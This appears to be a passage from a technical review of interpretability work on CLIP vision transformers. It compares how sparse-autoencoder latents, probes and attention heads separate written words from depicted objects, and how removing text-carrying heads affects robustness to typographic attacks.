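Here $c$ is the cosine between the two latents' directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their lists of activations, and $r$ the ratio of the lengths of those lists. Suppose both latents point the same way and fire at 1.0 on ten dog photographs, but only the first fires at 0.5 on ten pictures of the word "dog". The error is 2.5/12.5 = 0.2, below the limit of 0.25, so the test would treat them as equivalent even though the first is fused and the second is an object latent.

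The head rankings of Liu and colleagues are far more stable. They agreed at 0.989 or higher across seeds, and all three ViT-B/16 runs selected the same heads. Averaging over the 1,024 latents in each head helps explain this, because it shrinks independent random changes in their scores by a factor of 32. The result supports the choice of heads, but individual latents could change a great deal between runs without affecting it.

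Head selection was less stable in InternVL3.5, one of the larger vision-language models. Two training runs yielded identical heads in the shallowest selected layer, but in the deepest, only a quarter of the heads selected in either run were selected in both. InternVL3.5 was also the model in which suppressing the selected heads had almost no effect.

### Measuring the effect of size

To test this directly, a researcher could train dictionaries of, for example, 3,072, 12,288 and 49,152 latents on the same CLIP activations, with the same number of latents active per picture and several seeds at each size. They would then run the five-image comparison for a hundred objects and record whether each object still has a fused latent. Counting word latents would be a poor substitute, because their number can rise even if every fused latent remains. Comparing the directions of the word and object latents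 would help identify cases where they look separate only because of absorption.

The cosine calculation also implies that an object and its name should separate in the smaller dictionaries if their cosine is low and the name often appears without the object in the training pictures. Objects that nearly always appear with their names should stay fused with them in larger dictionaries, or gain a third latent for the combination. If adding pictures of bare words to the training set produced the same separation without enlarging the dictionary, the training pictures would matter more than dictionary size.

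## How the choice of layer and token changes the split

A dictionary can learn word latents only if its training vectors carry information about written words. *Dyslexify* found that CLIP's class token carries little information about which word is in a picture until the second half of the network, whereas information about the object builds up gradually. A dictionary trained on the class token from an early layer could have object latents but no word latents because information about the words has not reached that token yet.

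### Probing the class token at every layer

*Dyslexify* printed a wrong class name at a random place on each ImageNet-100 picture, so every picture had two labels, one for the object and one for the word. It then trained two linear probes on the class token at each layer of five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Each probe picks the label with the highest weighted sum of the token's activations.

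The object probe improved gradually with depth. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of every model, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the end.

Both probes became more accurate after attention steps and tended to become less accurate after MLP steps. The gain makes sense because only attention can move information about the letters to the class token. The drop after MLP steps does not prove that this information is lost, because a linear probe also becomes less accurate when the information is still present but harder to extract linearly.

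The researchers also counted how many principal components are needed to explain 95% of the variance in the class token. In ViT-B, this number mostly rose after attention and fell after the MLP, especially in layers 3 to 7. Near the end of the network, however, the MLPs in layers 9 and 11 raised it, and attention in layer 11 lowered it sharply.

The probe results set a limit on what a dictionary can find. A latent $j$ fires when

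$$w_j\cdot x + b_j > 0$$

which is a linear test on the activation $x$, much like the probe's. (Top-K selection adds a competition between latents.) If a dictionary had a clean latent for each of the 100 printed words, a linear probe could use the same weights and score well. When a probe trained with labels does badly, the dictionary can't have such latents for most of the words. It could still have a latent for lettering in general, because detecting that a picture has writing on it is easier than identifying the word.

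At the end, a linear classifier can tell 100 words apart in three fonts with 99% accuracy, but this does not guarantee that an SAE will represent those words in a few latents. An SAE trains without labels, so it might spread the information over many latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

A dictionary trained on an early layer could also mislead in the five-image comparison. A class-token latent for dogs would fire on the photograph but not on the written word, like a pure object latent, even if CLIP merges the two a few layers later.

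Written words and depicted objects may come to share latents in the last layers, because CLIP's training loss applies only to the final embedding and pulls both a photograph of a dog and a picture of the word "dog" towards captions that mention dogs. The cosine between the word and object directions may therefore rise with depth, and a higher cosine reduces the reconstruction error from using one latent for both. Researchers could check for this rise by measuring the cosine at each layer, without training a sparse autoencoder.

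### The heads that bring words to the class token

To find the heads responsible, *Dyslexify* used 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and printed words across the two lowest rows of patches. The Typographic Attention Score of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ adds up, over all pictures, the share of the class token's attention to patches that goes to those rows:

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

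Here $A_t(x)$ is the attention to patch $t$ in picture $x$. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the text, 0.1 to other patches and 0.6 to the class token itself scores 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for that picture. A head that gives 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96 also scores 0.75, although only 0.04 of its attention goes to the image patches.

Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score well. The evidence is better for the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6. Its total attention to patches was higher on ImageNet-100 pictures with a word at a random place than on the originals, and this total alone separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.887. On pictures without text, more of the head's attention stays on the class token, so the head adds less information from the image.

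In ViT-B, the heads that scored at least two standard deviations above the mean were all in the second half of the network. The word probe's performance began to rise steeply only after the first of these heads.

To choose which heads to remove, the researchers then went down the ranking, switching off each head's contribution to the class token and keeping it off if accuracy on attacked pictures improved. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by a percentage point, or when switching off ten heads in a row had not helped.

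The table shows the results in per cent. The attacked pictures are ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words. In the blurring column, the researchers left CLIP unchanged and used text-detection software to find and blur the words. The last two columns show how often CLIP picked the right word from a short list when given a picture of a single word.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Attacked, text blurred | Reading, before | Reading, after |
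| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than 0.7 points in every model. The largest loss on the other ordinary datasets was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft.

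The main drawback of removing heads is that the models read words less accurately. ViT-B lost more than half of its accuracy on single words, while ViT-H and ViT-g lost about a fifth. Some information about words evidently still reaches the class token, especially in the larger models. Blurring the text also worked better than removing heads in all five models, by 1.7 points in ViT-B and 10.8 in ViT-g.

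Part of that gap may come from an incomplete search. *Dyslexify* lists 12 heads per layer for all five models, which is correct for ViT-B, but the four larger models have 16. If the search covered only 12 per layer, it skipped a quarter of the heads in those four models.

A second experiment varied the attention of the selected heads instead of removing them. The researchers fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches so that it summed to $1-\alpha$. For instance, if a head's class token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.1 and 0.3 to two patches, these become 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45 at $\alpha=0.4$. Attacks became less effective as $\alpha$ rose and more effective as it fell. This is good evidence that these heads carry the word from the patches to the class token, though they could also carry information about objects.

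### Most dictionaries sit at the end of the network

The main experiments on text latents all used late layers. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) trained dictionaries on patch tokens, but it too used a late layer, the final one, and did not test rendered text. The table compares the choices of layer and token.

| Study | Layer | Token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joseph and colleagues, text experiment | After the last layer | Only the class token can affect the answer |
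| Dreyer and colleagues | After the last layer | Class token |
| Liu and colleagues, main experiments | Head outputs in the last fifth of layers | Scores and suppression use the class token's attention |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | Final image embedding | Class token, after the last linear map |
| Ro and colleagues | After the last layer | Patch tokens |

The first three studies looked for text latents where the word probe is at or near its best. This was sensible, but their main results can't show which layer word latents first appear in, or whether a latent that is fused at the end comes from separate word and object latents in earlier layers.

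Liu and colleagues chose the last fifth of the layers partly because the outputs of different heads become less alike there. In ViT-B/16 this leaves only layers 10 and 11, so they suppressed no heads in layer 6, which contains the head with the highest Typographic Attention Score in ViT-B.

Suppressing late heads still worked at least as well as the wider search in *Dyslexify*. When Liu and colleagues reran *Dyslexify* on the same five models, it averaged 66.1% on RTA-100 and 70.9% on PAINT, compared with 69.9% and 70.9% for suppressing late heads chosen by clarity. So CLIP probably adds information about the word to the class token at several depths, and the last layers' additions strongly affect the answer. Running a word probe after suppressing only the late heads would show whether the class token still contains information about the word from earlier layers.

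Liu and colleagues also trained dictionaries on earlier layers to see where their two scores, clarity and text attribution, agree about which heads carry text. In the first three layers of ViT-B/16 and in layers 4 to 10 of ViT-L/14, the correlation fluctuated around zero. It became consistently positive from about the middle of each network. In the last fifth, the scores agreed in all 29 layers of the five models. If agreement and disagreement were equally likely and the layers independent, the probability of this would be

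$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{29}\approx 1.9\times10^{-9}$$

Layers of the same model are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge, so the real evidence is weaker than this figure suggests.

The trend fits the probe results, since both suggest that CLIP's specialised text heads are in the second half of the network. But the early disagreement could also come from the Clarity Score. A latent for a diagonal edge or a striped texture has top images that show many different things, so its clarity would be as low as a word latent's. If early layers have many such latents, low clarity there is only weak evidence that a latent responds to text.

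### The best layers for hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues report in their abstract that switching off latents works best in the middle layers, but they compared layers only on the tasks with celebrities' hair colour and birds' backgrounds. For text, they tested only the last layer, although the sentence in the abstract that reports the middle-layer result also lists typographic attacks among the tasks.

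The reported accuracy for both tasks is for the group of pictures that the model gets wrong most often. Under the strict rule, latents were selected to improve both accuracy on that group and overall accuracy, while the relaxed rule allowed losses of up to four points in other groups. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Task | No ablation | Best, strict rule | Best, relaxed rule | Last layer, relaxed rule |
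| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) | 83.3% |
| Backgrounds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) | 23.8% |

The advantage of the middle layers is small for hair colour. The percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, so the best result under the strict rule is 146 correct answers, compared with 145 (80.6%) for the last layer. Under the relaxed rule, the lead is six photographs. Joseph and colleagues also tried up to five dictionaries per layer and reported the best, which makes a lead of one photograph even less meaningful.

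The result for backgrounds is more convincing. The percentages fit a group of 642 pictures, and under the relaxed rule CLIP classified about 82 more of them correctly with layer 5 than with the last layer. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as land and water are easier to remove early, before CLIP mixes them with other information, and that localised features such as hair are easier to remove later.

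A written word is localised too, but the comparison with hair is limited because the class token gets hardly any information about which word it is until halfway through the network. A middle-layer ablation could still help if the dictionary covers the patch tokens, since it could remove information about the letters before the attention heads copy it to the class token.

### Active latents on patches and the class token

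Patch tokens and the class token also differ in how many latents they activate. Joseph and colleagues give separate counts for the outputs of the first six MLPs in ViT-B/32. The table shows the average number of active latents per token at one setting of the L1 penalty.

| Layer | All tokens | Class token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57 | 3 |
| 1 | 250 | 4 |
| 2 | 294 | 12 |
| 3 | 417 | 7 |
| 4 | 406 | 16 |
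| 5 | 368 | 31 |

Because 49 of the 50 tokens are patches, the middle column is close to the figure for patches alone. The counts depend heavily on the penalty. When the penalty is a tenth as strong, layer 5 has an average of 1,841 active latents per token and 1,285 on the class token.

In dictionaries for the residual stream, the class token goes from few active latents to many around layers 6 and 7. Although information about written words arrives at a similar depth, the new latents probably represent mainly objects and scenes, because most ImageNet pictures contain little writing.

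The difference matters for Top-K dictionaries because they allow every token the same number of active latents. Suppose a patch showing part of a letter would activate 400 latents without a limit, and the latent for the letter is the 100th strongest. With $k=64$, that latent does not fire, and the patch seems to contain no lettering. Patches in the centre of the picture also activate more latents than those at the edges, so a fair comparison would put the written word and the animal at the same position in the picture.

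### Whether patch tokens carry letter shapes earlier

Information about the letters has to be in the patch tokens before any head can copy it to the class token. Head 5 of layer 6 attends more to patches when a picture contains text, so by that layer the patches must already contain something that marks them as text. A patch-token dictionary may plausibly show latents for letters or parts of letters several layers before a class-token dictionary shows latents for words. The probes in *Dyslexify* can't test this because they use only the class token.

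*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) provides indirect evidence from outlier tokens, a few patch tokens whose vectors become much longer than the rest. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, these appear after the MLP of layer 6, usually on plain background. Earlier research found that an outlier token loses most of the information about its own patch and holds information about the whole image instead.

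Fewer than ten neurons seem to cause the outliers. Jiang and colleagues moved an outlier by copying each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and setting the neuron's activation to zero on all other patches. When they moved outliers onto the patches under an attack word, robustness to typographic attacks improved by 43%.

An outlier overwrites what its patch contained, so much of the word's influence must still have depended on those patches around the middle of the network. The result doesn't show whether they held strokes, letters or the whole word. The class token also attends heavily to outliers, so moving them could affect the answer in other ways.

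A more direct test would be to train a word probe at each layer on the patches under the letters, including anagrams such as "dog" and "god" among the words. If each patch represents only its own letter, a probe that adds up the patches without regard to position will confuse the two words. At any layer where the probe can tell them apart, the patches must also contain information about the order of the letters.

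### Local and global latents

If outlier tokens hold information about the whole image, a patch-token latent may fire far from the thing it represents. Ro and colleagues measured this with the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). They cropped an image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch in each direction, so that most patches contained exactly the same pixels in both crops. They then compared where a latent fired in the shared area:

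$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

The two maps $M$ show how latent $j$'s activation is distributed over the shared patches of image $m$, one of the five images that activate it most. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared area. In ViT-B/16 that area is 13 patches wide, so $D\approx18.4$. A latent whose activation moves by three patches scores 3/18.4 = 0.16.

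Ro and colleagues called latents local if they scored at or below a threshold (0.14 for ViT-B/16) and global if they scored above it. Of that model's 24,576 latents, 17,329 were local and 7,247 global. Together they make up the whole dictionary, so they must include any latents that never fire, for which the score is meaningless.

Global latents fired mainly on outlier tokens, with an average activation of 83.5 there and 1.7 elsewhere. Local latents averaged 10.4 on outlier tokens and 31.5 elsewhere.

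The researchers removed either the global or the local latents from the patch tokens, then trained new linear classifiers on the average of what was left. For ViT-B/16, accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8% with all latents, 75.5% without the global ones and 64.9% without the local ones. But in a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, accuracy rose either way, from 80.7% to 82.1% without the global latents and to 82.9% without the local ones. A gain after removal is therefore poor evidence that a group was useless. CLIP's own answers don't use the final patch tokens, so the tests are also weak evidence about those answers.

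Whether a latent is local or global is a separate question from whether it responds to words or objects. A latent for the letter "d" and a latent for a dog's ear should both count as local, because each should fire on the patch that contains the letter or the ear in both crops. But by the last layer, information about a written word could also have spread to an outlier token on a blank wall, where a global latent might represent it.

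Recording only a latent's highest activation anywhere in the picture would not distinguish these two kinds of word latent. Ablating the local latent would leave the copy on the wall intact. The distinction matters most for larger vision-language models that receive CLIP's patch tokens.

Global latents could also be mistaken for word latents. In the examples that Ro and colleagues show, the top images of global latents often have less in common than those of local latents, which would give global latents low clarity. Using the Clarity Score to search a patch-token dictionary for text may then pick out latents unrelated to writing. Checking whether a latent fires on the letters would rule out many of them.
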